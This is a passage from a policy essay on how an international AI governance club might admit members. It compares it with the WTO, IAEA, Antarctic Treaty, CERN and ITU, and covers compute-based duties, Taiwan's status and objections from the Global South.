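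Five cases cannot show how much each factor contributed, especially since all five organizations survived. The United States also helped found all five, and it supplied much of what outsiders wanted, namely a huge market, nuclear technology and access to dollars. These histories are therefore weak evidence of how fast a coalition of middle powers could grow without the United States.

### What an AI club could offer

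Chips are the nearest equivalent to the chemicals controlled by the ozone protocol, but the protocol's members wanted to get rid of those chemicals, while an AI club's members would lose valuable chip sales. The protocol's import ban may be easier to copy. Members could refuse AI services from data centers that do not accept inspectors. This would put the most pressure on countries such as Malaysia, whose data centers largely serve customers elsewhere, and much less on China, which has a large home market.

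A club could also withhold access to frontier models, which developers can cut off in a day. The effect on a country outside the club would depend on how far those models are ahead of open-weight ones. If downloadable Chinese models stay about seven months behind the best American ones, that country would have roughly what members had seven months earlier. A school or a tax office could manage with the older models, but a hospital defending itself against hackers who use the newest ones might not be able to. Early access for cyber defense would therefore probably attract more governments than general access.

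It would make little sense for the club to withhold safety knowledge, because the founders would want every developer to test its models well, including developers in countries that had refused to join. Much of the research is already public, as nuclear research was after the Geneva conference. The club would do better to give this knowledge away and pay for the staff and equipment that governments need to use it.

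The ozone fund shows how such help could win over particular countries. Its members set an amount for China and India's participation and increased the fund by that amount. An AI club could promise a larger fund if countries such as India and Malaysia joined, to pay for testing offices and computing power for public services. The ozone fund's first $240 million would pay for only a small part of one large AI data center today, so the founders could afford much more.

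WAICO would make all of this harder. Governments can join both, so WAICO need not reduce the club's membership, but what it offers developing countries limits what the club can ask of them in return. A government that gets training and free models from China will accept inspections only in exchange for something China can't supply, such as the best chips. The IAEA had the same problem when the United States and the Soviet Union were competing to give reactors away.

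Politics could slow the club's growth further. If governments join AI bodies the way Davis and Wilf found they joined the trade regime, American allies would be the first to join an American-led club. The states it most needed to bring under its rules might be the last to apply, and members might be slowest to admit them. In 1960, twelve years after GATT took effect, fewer than half of the world's countries belonged to it. The ozone protocol took 22 years to bring in every state, despite its penalties and its fund.

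The FATF's method might work faster, because it doesn't require outsiders to become members. An AI club could publish a list of countries that let developers ignore basic safety rules. Cloud companies, insurers and chip sellers would have to act on the list, as banks act on the FATF's, and they would probably do so only if their own regulators penalized careless dealings with listed countries. The FATF began monitoring its own members in 1991, nine years before it listed any outsider, and an AI club would be more credible if it also monitored its own members first. A list would have little effect on the United States or China, though, since few companies could afford to stop doing business with either.

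## Conditions a state must meet to join

If a club can put outsiders at a disadvantage, some of them will apply to join, and its members must decide what to require for admission. Members could set four kinds of condition.

| Kind of condition | What an AI agency might ask for | A body that does something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | A national regulator and a law that licenses frontier developers | FATF, which checks countries' laws against money laundering |
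| Technical | A list of large data centers and access for inspectors | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires an inspection agreement |
| Political | Shared values, or an alliance with the right members | GPAI, which asks for a commitment to human rights |
| Bargained | Whatever an existing member demands for its consent | The World Trade Organization |

A government can read legal and technical conditions in advance and prepare for them, but it learns the bargained conditions only during the talks, when members make their demands.

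### What existing bodies ask

The IAEA Statute sets few conditions for membership. An applicant must be able and willing to carry out the duties of membership and to act in accordance with the UN Charter. It doesn't need a nuclear law, a regulator or a reactor. Governments vote on whether an applicant meets the conditions, so the test is political in form, although most applicants pass easily.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states join first and meet the technical condition later. A state without nuclear weapons that joins now must start negotiating an inspection agreement with the IAEA by the day it deposits its accession document and bring the agreement into force within 18 months. North Korea joined in December 1985, but its agreement took effect only in April 1992. Several states with little or no nuclear material went decades without an agreement. The treaty sets no automatic penalty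 for missing the deadline. An AI treaty that copied it would need one, such as suspending the state's vote or halting chip deliveries.

To join GPAI, the AI partnership within the OECD, an applicant must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Members also pay €20,000 a year. The applicant fills in a form, and the existing members, 46 countries and the EU, decide by consensus with no fixed deadline. Only adherence to the recommendation has a clear yes-or-no answer. Saudi Arabia is a member, so the other members seem to interpret the human rights condition leniently.

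At the WTO, by contrast, almost everything is open to bargaining. Its founding agreement lets a government join "on terms to be agreed" without specifying them. Any member may join the working party that examines the applicant's trade laws, and may also ask for separate talks on tariffs. Each concession applies to all members, so the final package combines the largest concessions that any member won. *In the Club* (2014), a study of WTO membership and national wealth, notes that some outsiders want entry so badly that members can extract substantial concessions.

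### China's fifteen years of negotiation

China was one of GATT's 23 founders, but the government in Taiwan withdrew in 1950 after losing the mainland. Beijing never accepted that withdrawal as valid. In July 1986 it asked to resume China's place, and members treated the request largely as a new application. A working party began examining China's trade system the next year.

By early 1989 China's membership talks were close to success. The Tiananmen massacre that June stopped them for more than two years. After they resumed, China hoped to finish in time to be a founding member of the WTO in January 1995, but missed that date. One obstacle was that Washington resisted giving China the lighter obligations of a developing country because China exported so much.

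China's most important negotiation was with the United States. Premier Zhu Rongji brought large concessions to Washington in April 1999, but President Clinton turned them down. A month later American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and China broke off the talks. The two governments signed a deal that November. China then reached agreements with the EU in May 2000 and with Mexico, the last member with a separate claim, in September 2001. China joined on December 11, 2001. Taiwan, which had applied separately in 1990, joined three weeks later because members had agreed that China should enter first, although no trade rule required this.

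China's terms were stricter than those of earlier members in several ways:

- For 12 years, other members could restrict a surge of Chinese goods on weaker evidence of harm than they needed against anyone else.
- For 15 years, they could use prices from other countries to calculate whether Chinese companies were selling below cost, which usually led to higher duties.
- Members reviewed China's compliance every year for eight years, with a final review in the tenth.
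- China gave up export taxes on all but 84 products, while most older members had made no such promise.
- China held its average tariff ceiling to about 10%. Brazil and India, members since 1948, had ceilings averaging roughly 30% and 50%.

A condition bargained at entry can create an enforceable obligation. In 2014 China lost a WTO case over its limits on rare earth exports, partly because of a promise about export taxes it had made when it joined. But the strict entry terms did not settle the argument over China's membership. *Who Joins the Club?* (Davis 2025) reports that many people now ask whether admitting China was a mistake, citing its compliance record and its gains as a rival.

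The talks on China's accession to the World Trade Organization let each member seek whatever it wanted from China. If an AI agency worked the same way, a member could delay an applicant's entry over mineral exports or a border dispute, even though settling those issues would not make AI training runs safer.

### How far alliances explain admission

To see whether cases like China's are typical, the political scientist Christina Davis studied the membership provisions of more than 300 organizations. *Discriminatory Clubs* (Davis 2023) argues that these provisions let governments favor friends and exclude rivals. In an interview with Genieser, in *Members Only*, she compared the organizations to golf clubs, which choose members for who they are, rather than soccer teams, which choose players for how well they play. According to a Korean official she spoke to, when his country wanted to join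 the OECD in the 1980s, it was politely told that the club was exclusive and never got a clear reason why it didn't qualify. South Korea joined in 1996.

The most detailed figures come from an earlier article, *The forces of attraction*, in which Davis and Pratt (2020) tracked membership in 231 economic organizations from 1949 to 2014. For each year, they recorded whether each eligible state was a member, leaving out organizations that accept any state and regional organizations outside the state's own region. They then compared membership with alliances, trade, income, democracy and past conflicts.

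Alliances clearly affected membership. If a state was allied with 42% of an organization's members instead of 15%, its estimated chance of belonging rose from 35% to 41%. An alliance with the member that had the largest economy added 12 percentage points. Trade with the members also mattered.

Davis and Pratt also estimated that about 44% of membership decisions fit the alliance explanation better and 56% fit the trade explanation better. The shares reversed when they measured ties only with the largest economy. Most decisions reflected some mixture of the two, so the first estimate doesn't mean that alliances alone decided 44% of cases.

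Governments with similar interests may form alliances and also join the same organizations, so the figures can't prove that one causes the other. Davis and Pratt therefore looked at 68 states whose alliances had changed abruptly, as Turkey's did when it joined NATO in 1952. Over the next five years, these states were more likely to join organizations with their new allies and less likely to join organizations with their former allies. This evidence is stronger, though a change of alliance often comes with other changes at home.

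Alliances affected membership more than twice as much in security organizations as in economic ones, and least in environmental ones. Davis and Pratt suggest that this is because environmental bodies mostly restrict harmful activity and have few benefits to give allies. By that reasoning, an AI agency that only limited training runs would face less favoritism than one that distributed chips and access to frontier models. But most governments see frontier AI as a security matter, so alliances would probably affect membership in either kind of agency more than they do in environmental bodies.

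Alliances also mattered less where admission was harder, but this doesn't show that strict tests keep politics out. Davis and Pratt counted admission as strict when it needed a supermajority, unanimity or a committee's approval, so they measured how many votes an applicant needed, not how exact its conditions were. Davis reports that few organizations require standardized reviews of compliance, so there is little evidence on how well such reviews resist favoritism.

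Her findings still suggest that a supposedly technical test is vulnerable to political bias when it depends on judgment. If the condition is "adequate national oversight of AI," members can find an ally's regulator adequate and a rival's inadequate on similar facts. They have less room to disagree about the number of chips in a building, though a member could still claim to have secret intelligence about a second building.

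### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), one of the first detailed schemes for AI, set mostly legal conditions. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Examiners would check whether a country had put the international standards into its own law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them. The scheme was modeled partly on FATF, which grades both a country's rules and their results, and partly on ICAO, which audits how well governments oversee their airlines.

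Certification would matter because it would affect trade. Participating states would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling AI chips to those countries. Aviation already works somewhat like this. If American officials find that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, they can bar its airlines from operating in the United States.

To keep the trade limits in force, Trager and colleagues also proposed that, after a transition period, a country could keep its certificate only if its own laws imposed the same limits on others. Governments usually hesitate to impose sanctions because each would rather let someone else bear the cost. Under this rule, a government that failed to act would lose its own access to certified markets.

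The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether a model trained in an uncertified country wrote some of the software in a car. Trager and colleagues recognized that software is harder to control than physical goods, and AI now contributes to far more products than it did in 2023. A ban on AI services alone, similar to the ozone protocol's import ban, would be easier to enforce.

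National regulators, not international inspectors, would deal with the companies. This would protect trade secrets and suit a country such as Britain. It would reassure China much less, because China would have to trust an American regulator's account of American labs. The organization could offer to monitor companies directly for poorer countries, so that a government without specialists could still qualify.

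Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the organization's structure within six months of a global summit. Governments have held several AI summits since, but no one has founded an organization that certifies countries.

### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), O'Keefe, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, proposed that the United States and its democratic allies form a club. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, especially with members in the Global South, and prevent non-members from undercutting them, mainly through controls on chips and cloud computing. Most states that accepted these three commitments could join.

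The club would write standards, and each member would put them into its own law. Experts from the organization and from other members would check the results. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

O'Keefe saw that generous benefits could also weaken the club. If a member received chips and copies of frontier models, it could leave and keep them. Remote access to a model would be safer to offer, since the provider can cut it off, but it would leave the recipient more dependent. He wanted the countries receiving help to lead its design from the start.

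He left open whether only democracies could join. He also warned that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the club unless it admitted China. A political condition that excluded China would therefore work only as long as the club kept its technical advantage in chips.

The United States has used access to AI chips as leverage but left out most of the rest of O'Keefe's proposal. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for chip access. The Trump administration dropped it that May, days before companies had to comply, and negotiated chip sales directly with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) recommended keeping some form of tiers, treating partners such as India and Poland better, and using chips to strike deals with unaligned countries. Pax Silica now includes many of the allies O'Keefe had in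 mind, but published accounts mention no duty to regulate frontier AI. Altman's July 2026 offer of technology to those who follow the rules is closer to O'Keefe's idea.

### Joining the draft superintelligence agreement

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues imposes strict duties on members but sets hardly any conditions for joining. None of its fifteen articles deals mainly with admission, and it does not require members to be democracies or allies.

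Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member must find every cluster above the draft's 16-chip limit, move it into a declared facility, and submit a register with locations, quantities and serial numbers. It must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the coalition's technical body must approve each move. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present for any medium-sized training run and approve it in writing.

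That timetable suits founders better than latecomers. A state that joined two years after the agreement took effect would already have missed the 120-day deadline. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids this by counting a late joiner's deadline from the day it deposits its ratification or accession document, and an AI treaty could easily do the same.

Membership would cost governments little in dues, because only Executive Council members would pay for the regular budget. The loss of control would be a greater burden. India, for example, would need permission from two foreign governments to train a model far smaller than today's best.

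### One applicant, step by step

Arvania, a hypothetical country, has no AI law and one large data center, owned by a foreign cloud company. The center holds the equivalent of 20,000 H100 chips, which would cost $625 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Arvania applies to join an agency whose only membership conditions are legal and technical.

| Months | What Arvania does | What the agency does |
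|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Applies and declares its data center | Publishes the conditions, appoints examiners and checks the declaration |
| 4 to 14 | Passes a law and sets up a regulator | Supplies a model law and trains staff; inspections begin |
| 14 to 20 | Runs the regulator for a trial period | Tests whether the regulator can trace and stop a training run |
| 20 to 22 | Corrects any failures | Publishes a pass or fail on each condition |
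| 22 to 24 | Ratifies the treaty after approval | Votes on admission |

The declaration is fairly easy to check. Twenty thousand H100s would draw about 30 megawatts, including cooling, so a building that drew 60 would need an explanation. The examiners could also compare the chips' serial numbers with the seller's records.

The center's owner may be a bigger obstacle than the hardware, because it has promised its customers secrecy and its own government may object to foreign inspectors. Arvania could make inspectors' access a condition of the center's operating license, but the company might threaten to build its next center elsewhere. The agency could help by applying the same condition to every member, so that the company couldn't avoid it by moving to another member state.

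A small country would find it much harder to staff a regulator than to fund one. Fifteen employees at $100,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, about 0.25% of the price of the chips. But they would need to understand large training runs, and the company they regulate could pay them several times as much. Direct monitoring of the kind Trager and colleagues proposed would let Arvania qualify with fewer specialists of its own.

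A new regulator also has no record to judge. Many countries have passed FATF's legal tests and then enforced their laws poorly, so the examiners should see Arvania's regulator at work before they approve it. They might ask the regulator to identify who ran a particular job on the chips. They might then have it order the company to stop a test run, and time how long the stop takes.

If existing members could also bargain, the two-year wait might continue indefinitely. One member might ask Arvania to stop serving Chinese customers, and another might want a share of its lithium. Arvania could meet every published condition by month 20 and still be waiting to join in year six.

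Members have the most influence over a state before they admit it, which is a reason to ask for the law and the regulator first. But if inspections also had to wait for membership, the data center would run uninspected for two years. In this procedure, inspectors arrive in month 4 and Arvania gets its vote at the end. It could attend as an observer until then.

Someone must still decide whether Arvania is ready. The agency's own staff would probably judge most consistently, but governments rarely let staff decide who joins. Examiners from member states know how regulators work, though they may be lenient with a friendly state or expect a favor later. A vote of all the members would give the decision the most authority but also leave the most room for the favoritism Davis describes.

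The agency could combine expert examination with a political vote by having examiners publish a report on each applicant and requiring a vote only to reject those that pass. A state that passed every test would become a member after 60 days unless two-thirds of the governing board voted against it and explained which published condition it had failed. The WTO's dispute rules have a similar default, under which a panel's ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it or a party appeals. The applicant's rivals could still vote no, but to block it they would need many other members to join them in contradicting the report.

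The United States and China would probably resist giving up a veto over new members. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers a possible compromise. Members could normally buy chips from one another, subject to tracking, but every Executive Council member would have to consent to each sale of chipmaking equipment, based on the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or give up its membership. The two governments could then admit a state they did not fully trust and still keep it from building its own chip factories.

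## Observers, associates and other ranks below full membership

Most international organizations have a rank for states that can't or won't become full members, such as Arvania's temporary observer seat, and several have one for companies. The same title can mean different things in different organizations, so the table defines each rank by four rights.

| Rank | Attend | Speak | Vote | Receive benefits |
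|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Associate member, which pays part of a member's dues | Most meetings | Yes | No | Some, often in line with what it pays |
| Partner, which signs up for particular projects | Project meetings | On the project | No | Those in its agreement |
| Observer | Open meetings | Usually | No | Few |
| Non-state member, such as a company or university | Mostly technical meetings | Yes | No | Early sight of the technical work |

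### Earning a vote in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty, which 12 states signed in 1959, reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and science. Any UN member may join, but only the Consultative Parties make decisions. To become one, a state that joins later must do substantial scientific research in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition. It must also accept the treaty's environmental protocol, and every existing Consultative Party must agree. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, counts 58 parties, of which 29 can vote (the 12 original signatories and 17 that qualified later). The other 29 attend as observers, which they have been allowed to do only since 1983.

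Some members of the Antarctic Treaty were quickly promoted to voting status. India joined in August 1983 and had a vote by September, and China gained one in 1985. Malaysia and other developing countries were attacking the treaty at the UN as a rich countries' club at the time, which probably helped both applications. But no state has been promoted since the Czech Republic in 2014.

Applications from Belarus, Canada and Türkiye all failed at the parties' meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026. Belarus had been waiting since 2019 and Canada since 2021. Ferrada describes how these two applications became linked. Belarus supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine has a vote. Russia and China, in turn, questioned whether Canada did enough research. In Hiroshima, Russia cited Canada's lack of dedicated infrastructure and a fully developed national program.

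The Antarctic Treaty doesn't require a country to have a research station in order to vote, and the Netherlands won its vote in 1990 without one of its own. Founders don't have to keep passing the test that newcomers face, and Belgium, an original signatory, kept its vote even though it had no station between 1967 and 2009.

The Antarctic Treaty's voting states had 55% of the world's population in 2021, compared with 8% for the parties without a vote, according to the Antarctican Society's *Membership growth in the Antarctic Treaty*. But China and India accounted for nearly two-thirds of that 55%, and South Africa is the only African country with a vote.

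### Paying for a place at CERN

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives associate countries some of the benefits of membership in return for a financial contribution. According to CERN's *Our Member States*, it began with 12 European states and now has 25 members, which fund it and make the important decisions in its Council. Another 11 countries, including India, Pakistan, Brazil and Ukraine, are associates. An associate pays at least a tenth of what it would owe as a member. It has no vote, but its scientists can apply for jobs at CERN and its companies can bid for contracts.

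Japan, the United States, the EU and UNESCO are observers at CERN, so they can attend the Council's open sessions but cannot vote. CERN also lists 45 governments with cooperation agreements, including China and Iran.

The United States has done well as an observer at CERN. It contributed about $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors, and American physicists are one of the largest groups working there. A country that can contribute that much can negotiate good access without joining, but Kenya or Bolivia could not, so they lose more by being ranked below full members.

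Some CERN associates are preparing for full membership. Estonia spent about three and a half years at this stage before becoming a member in 2024, and Slovenia spent eight before joining in June 2025. Cyprus began in 2016 and was still preparing in February 2026, according to Cernipedia's *CERN Associate Member States*. Türkiye became an associate in 2015 without being on this track and is still an associate. Full membership costs a good deal more, so the delays don't prove that members are keeping anyone out.

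### Companies without a vote

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) admits companies as well as governments. Global Partners Digital's *International Telecommunication Union* reports 194 member states and more than 1,000 non-government members. A company that joins as a Sector Member can attend the ITU's governing Council, its treaty conference, and all the study groups in its sector, where specialists write technical standards. An Associate can take part in only one study group, according to the ITU's *Membership categories*. Universities have a separate rank with lower fees.

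Only states vote on certain matters at the ITU, but CADE's *International Telecommunication Union* reports that everyone takes part equally in the technical discussions. The ITU's standards aren't binding, yet manufacturers and governments adopt them widely. A company can therefore greatly influence a standard without voting on it.

Governments control who gets in. The ITU's secretary-general admits new companies provisionally, and the Council, made up of 48 states, confirms them. Under ITU's *Terms & Conditions*, a member more than six months late with its fees loses its rights until it pays.

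The fees themselves keep some organisations out. ECNL (2025), a group that works on non-profit law, puts them at over 30,000 Swiss francs a year for a Sector Member, over 10,000 for an Associate and around 4,000 for a university. A large technology company could easily pay the highest fee, but a small charity might have to choose between paying it and hiring someone.

An AI agency would need the frontier labs in its working groups, since they know most about how developers train and test advanced AI models. It could charge the labs high fees and admit charities and universities for free. The labs should have no vote on which models are too dangerous to release, and they should leave the room when inspectors report on them. Even then, a working group made up mostly of lab employees would tend to write tests that the labs can pass, so government testing institutes would have to send enough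 of their own experts to prevent this.

### Taiwan

The ITU also lets governments whose status is disputed take part. It invited Palestine to its 2026 treaty conference under a special resolution, according to a briefing by the Caribbean telecoms body CTU (2025). Taiwan is a harder case because only about a dozen governments recognize it as a state. Yet an agency that tracks chips would want to start counting there, since Taiwan makes most leading-edge AI chips.

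| Body | Taiwan's position | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization | Member, as a "separate customs territory" | The same as any member |
| Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission | "Fishing entity" under the name Chinese Taipei | Takes part in decisions and must follow them |
| World Health Assembly | Observer from 2009 to 2016, uninvited since | None |
| IAEA | Outside since 1971, but inspected | None |
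| Pax Silica | Took part in the June 2026 summit as a non-signatory, according to CNA's *美主導矽盛世倡議成員增至24個 聚焦AI供應鏈安全* (2026) | Attends |

The WTO admits customs territories that run their own trade policy, so its members never had to decide whether Taiwan is a state. The Pacific fisheries body found a similar formula because Taiwan has one of the world's largest tuna fleets, and catch limits would have meant little without it. Taiwan also fishes heavily in the Indian Ocean, but the tuna commission there belongs to the FAO, a UN agency, and has not admitted Taiwan. Both bodies had much the same need for Taiwan, and the difference was the link to the UN, where Beijing has held China's seat since 1971.

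Taiwan's place in the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, depended on a new invitation each year. The invitations stopped in 2017, after Taiwan elected a president Beijing distrusted. Taiwan was still asking to be let in in 2024, when the Pacific news agency PINA published *Taiwan is an indispensable partner in the global health network*. *中國阻台參與WHA替友邦「寫好論述」？* (胡, 2026) describes an apparently internal Chinese document suggesting that Beijing began organizing against Taiwan's participation weeks before the 2026 assembly.

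The IAEA's arrangement with Taiwan is the oddest. In March 1972, after Taiwan had lost its place, the agency sent its members *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States that put the IAEA in charge of inspections. Taiwan accepted more intrusive checks in 1998, earlier than most IAEA members, according to NSC's *IAEA*, a page by its nuclear regulator. The log entries in NSC's *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan* total 68 person-days of visits and related work in the first half of 2025. One visit was to the research reactor that Taiwan shut down in 1988 under pressure from the United States, which had learned of a secret weapons program. The IAEA (2024) covers Taiwan in its yearly statement on inspections with a footnote that reads "And Taiwan, China."

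An AI agency would do best to copy the WTO and open its treaty to any state or customs territory that controls its own chip exports. Taiwan would then have a vote and a duty to report the advanced chips it ships. China has accepted such arrangements in trade and fishing, although its relations with Taiwan are worse now than when both joined the WTO. If China refused, the agency could instead sign a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States, and inspectors could still count chips as they left the factory. But Taiwan would then have some of the heaviest duties in the system and no say in them. An observer seat that depends on a yearly invitation would be worth little to Taiwan or the agency, because an unrelated dispute could end it.

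### Lighter duties with full rights

The Antarctic Treaty gives fewer rights to states that do less research, and CERN gives fewer to states that pay less. An AI agency could instead give every member the same rights and impose more duties on those with more compute. The thresholds below are illustrative and measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Largest data center in the country | Duties | Rights |
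|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | A short yearly declaration, incident reports, and notice before building anything larger | Attend, speak, vote, receive all benefits |
| 1,000 to 100,000 chips | The above, plus a chip register, a national regulator and visits by inspectors | The same |
| Over 100,000 chips | The above, plus notice of large training runs and continuous monitoring | The same |

At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, the first threshold is about $31 million worth of chips and the second about $3.1 billion. A country such as Malawi could probably meet its duties with one part-time official. The agency would have to count all the chips in each country, or a government could stay below a threshold by splitting a large cluster among several buildings. Chipmaking needs separate duties, because a scale based only on data centers would give Taiwan and the Netherlands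 too few.

The IAEA already does something like this for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with very little nuclear material. They can sign a "small quantities protocol," which suspends most of the detailed inspection rules without affecting their votes. The original version left inspectors so little information that the IAEA warns its ability to draw a credible conclusion about such states each year is limited. In 2005 the Board revised the standard text to require an initial report and allow inspections, but some states kept the old one. Saudi Arabia did so until the end of 2024, while it was building its first reactor. An AI agency should therefore be able to visit even the states with the lightest duties, especially since shipping chips is much easier than building a reactor.

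If a state needed 5% of the world's compute to vote, every state except the United States and China would be an observer. If every member could vote instead, states with few duties would hold nearly all the votes. The United States would object that countries with nothing to inspect could impose inspections on American labs. If dues were also based on compute, it would pay most of the budget but have only one vote in about 190.

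A double majority would partly answer this objection. Changing the heaviest duties would require a majority of all members and a majority of the states that carry those duties. Only a handful of states would carry them at first, so two or three governments could block a stricter rule. This is a serious drawback, but a smaller one than leaving the other 190 states without a vote on anything.

### Whether a lower rank is temporary

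Critics of lower ranks say that they become permanent second-class membership, and the Antarctic record since 2014 supports this view. The states that already have a vote decide who else gets one, and each has something to lose by sharing. Defenders usually reply that a lower rank lets a state take part before it can afford the duties of full membership. CERN's experience supports this. Estonia and Slovenia used the associate rank to prepare for membership, and Pakistani physicists get most of the practical benefits at a fraction of the cost of full membership.

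The reply is weaker for an AI agency. CERN's Council governs a laboratory, and a country that dislikes its decisions can stay away. An AI agency would make rules about what a country may build, and its associates might have to follow them. Cost is a good reason to reduce a poor country's dues and paperwork, but not to take away its vote. In GPAI, all member countries take part on an equal footing, including non-OECD members such as Senegal and Serbia.

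Lower ranks still make sense for a government that is waiting for approval or wants to watch before committing. The treaty could limit an applicant's wait by giving it a vote once it had met its duties for five years, unless two-thirds of the members objected. If the Antarctic Treaty had contained that rule, and Canada's research had counted as sufficient, Canada would have become a Consultative Party in 2026. Belarus could have claimed a vote on the same grounds in 2024, and Ukraine would have needed 19 other states to help block it.

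## The objections of states left out of the founding

A government that can only observe, or can join only after others have written the rules, may object on three grounds. It may think that states affected by the rules should help write them, that rules written by a few states will favor those states, or that states will not follow rules they did not help write. A founding club could answer one of these objections and leave another unanswered.

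At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). She said they should not simply receive standards they had little part in creating, and she warned against repeating the economic imbalances of earlier decades. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the session, said that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN that year, up from five delegations four years earlier.

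### How many states took no part

People who say that most of the world has no voice in AI governance usually cite the finding that 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none of seven AI initiatives outside the UN. The finding comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which examined the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe convention, a GPAI declaration, a G7 statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

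| UN regional group | Countries | Took part in none |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The count depends on which initiatives are included. Only seven countries took part in all seven, but one was a G7 statement, so no country outside the G7 could have. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, and it gave countries no credit for belonging to the African Union or the EU. These choices explain the regional pattern less well than they explain the count.

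*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) was still using the figure of 118 countries that had taken part in none of the seven initiatives in January 2026, but some of those countries have since signed up to WAICO. Of WAICO's 38 signatories, Brazil, China and Indonesia had already endorsed the G20 principles, one of the seven initiatives. At least three of the four eastern European signatories (Russia, Belarus, Serbia and Georgia) must also have taken part in an initiative, because only one country in that region had taken part in none. At most 32 signatories were therefore among the 118, which leaves at least 86 countries that have taken part in neither WAICO nor any of the seven initiatives.

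If an invitation counts as inclusion, the UN's Global Dialogue would reduce the number of states left out to zero. Not every invited state attended, however. The co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts the number at nearly 170. The Dialogue is also a place to exchange views, with no power to negotiate a treaty.

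Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that inclusion means playing a significant role in originating an agreement, not attending on the sidelines or signing a finished text. By that standard, even the nine governments that signed the WAICO agreement after its launch had little say in it.

### What governments of the Global South ask for

Uruguay spoke in Geneva for the Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of developing countries that negotiates together at the UN. The *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue." The group asked for permanent support for universities, regulators and research centers, along with technology transfer and voluntary funding. It wanted the UN to remain the main forum and governments to remain free to set national policy. It endorsed human oversight and other safety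 principles but did not ask for any power to inspect or slow frontier labs. A club that offered these countries only a vote on training limits would give most of them something they have not requested.

The African Union adopted an AI strategy in 2024. Okolo and Raji describe it as covering harm to the environment, bias and misuse of data, unemployment and unequal access, and threats to African values and native knowledge. The strategy treats electronic waste and data centers' water use as AI risks, which a club of states with frontier labs might easily leave off its agenda. In 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI that came with a proposed $60 billion fund. South Africa has gone further on rules. *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that it wanted the General Assembly to commit governments to developing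 a framework for AI.

India and Brazil both supported a 2025 BRICS statement that put the UN at the center of AI governance, but a year later Brazil signed the WAICO agreement and India did not. According to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), Indian minister Kirti Vardhan Singh had told the Geneva meeting that dialogue on AI governance must take place at the UN and that the Global South must first close its gaps in capacity.

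Commentators have offered other explanations for India's absence. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026) points to its tensions with China and its technology partnerships with the United States. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) also mentions security concerns, and warns that India could lose influence because many of its BRICS partners have joined. India can probably bear that risk better than Laos could, since it has a large technology industry and needs Chinese training less. Its choice also suggests that governments judge a founding seat by who else is in the organization and who leads it.

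The governments disagree about human rights too. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the G77's Geneva statement. Uruguay delivered that statement, but when it spoke for itself, it supported AI grounded in international human rights law. Anyone filling a seat "for the Global South" would therefore have to take sides among its governments on some questions.

### A say for those whom the rules affect

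The argument for giving excluded states a say is that people are entitled to help make rules that seriously affect them, and that a founding club's rules would seriously affect people outside it. The second premise is easy to believe. American language models received about 93% of visits to such services worldwide in August 2025, according to a RAND analysis cited by Third World Network. If the United States and its partners decide what those models may do, they also decide it for users in Lagos and Lima.

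The obvious reply is that a treaty binds only its members, so a state that dislikes the rules can stay out, and one that joins later has consented to them.

In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber explains why a state's free choice to join an organization can be weak evidence that it wanted the organization to exist. Some states have what he calls "go-it-alone power": they can create an organization without the others and so end the situation the others preferred. In one of his main cases, Mexico's leaders were content without a free trade agreement with the United States until Canada signed one in 1988, which put Mexico at risk of losing exports and investment to Canada. Joining what became the North American Free Trade Agreement was better than staying out, but Gruber thinks Mexico's leaders would rather have kept the earlier arrangement.

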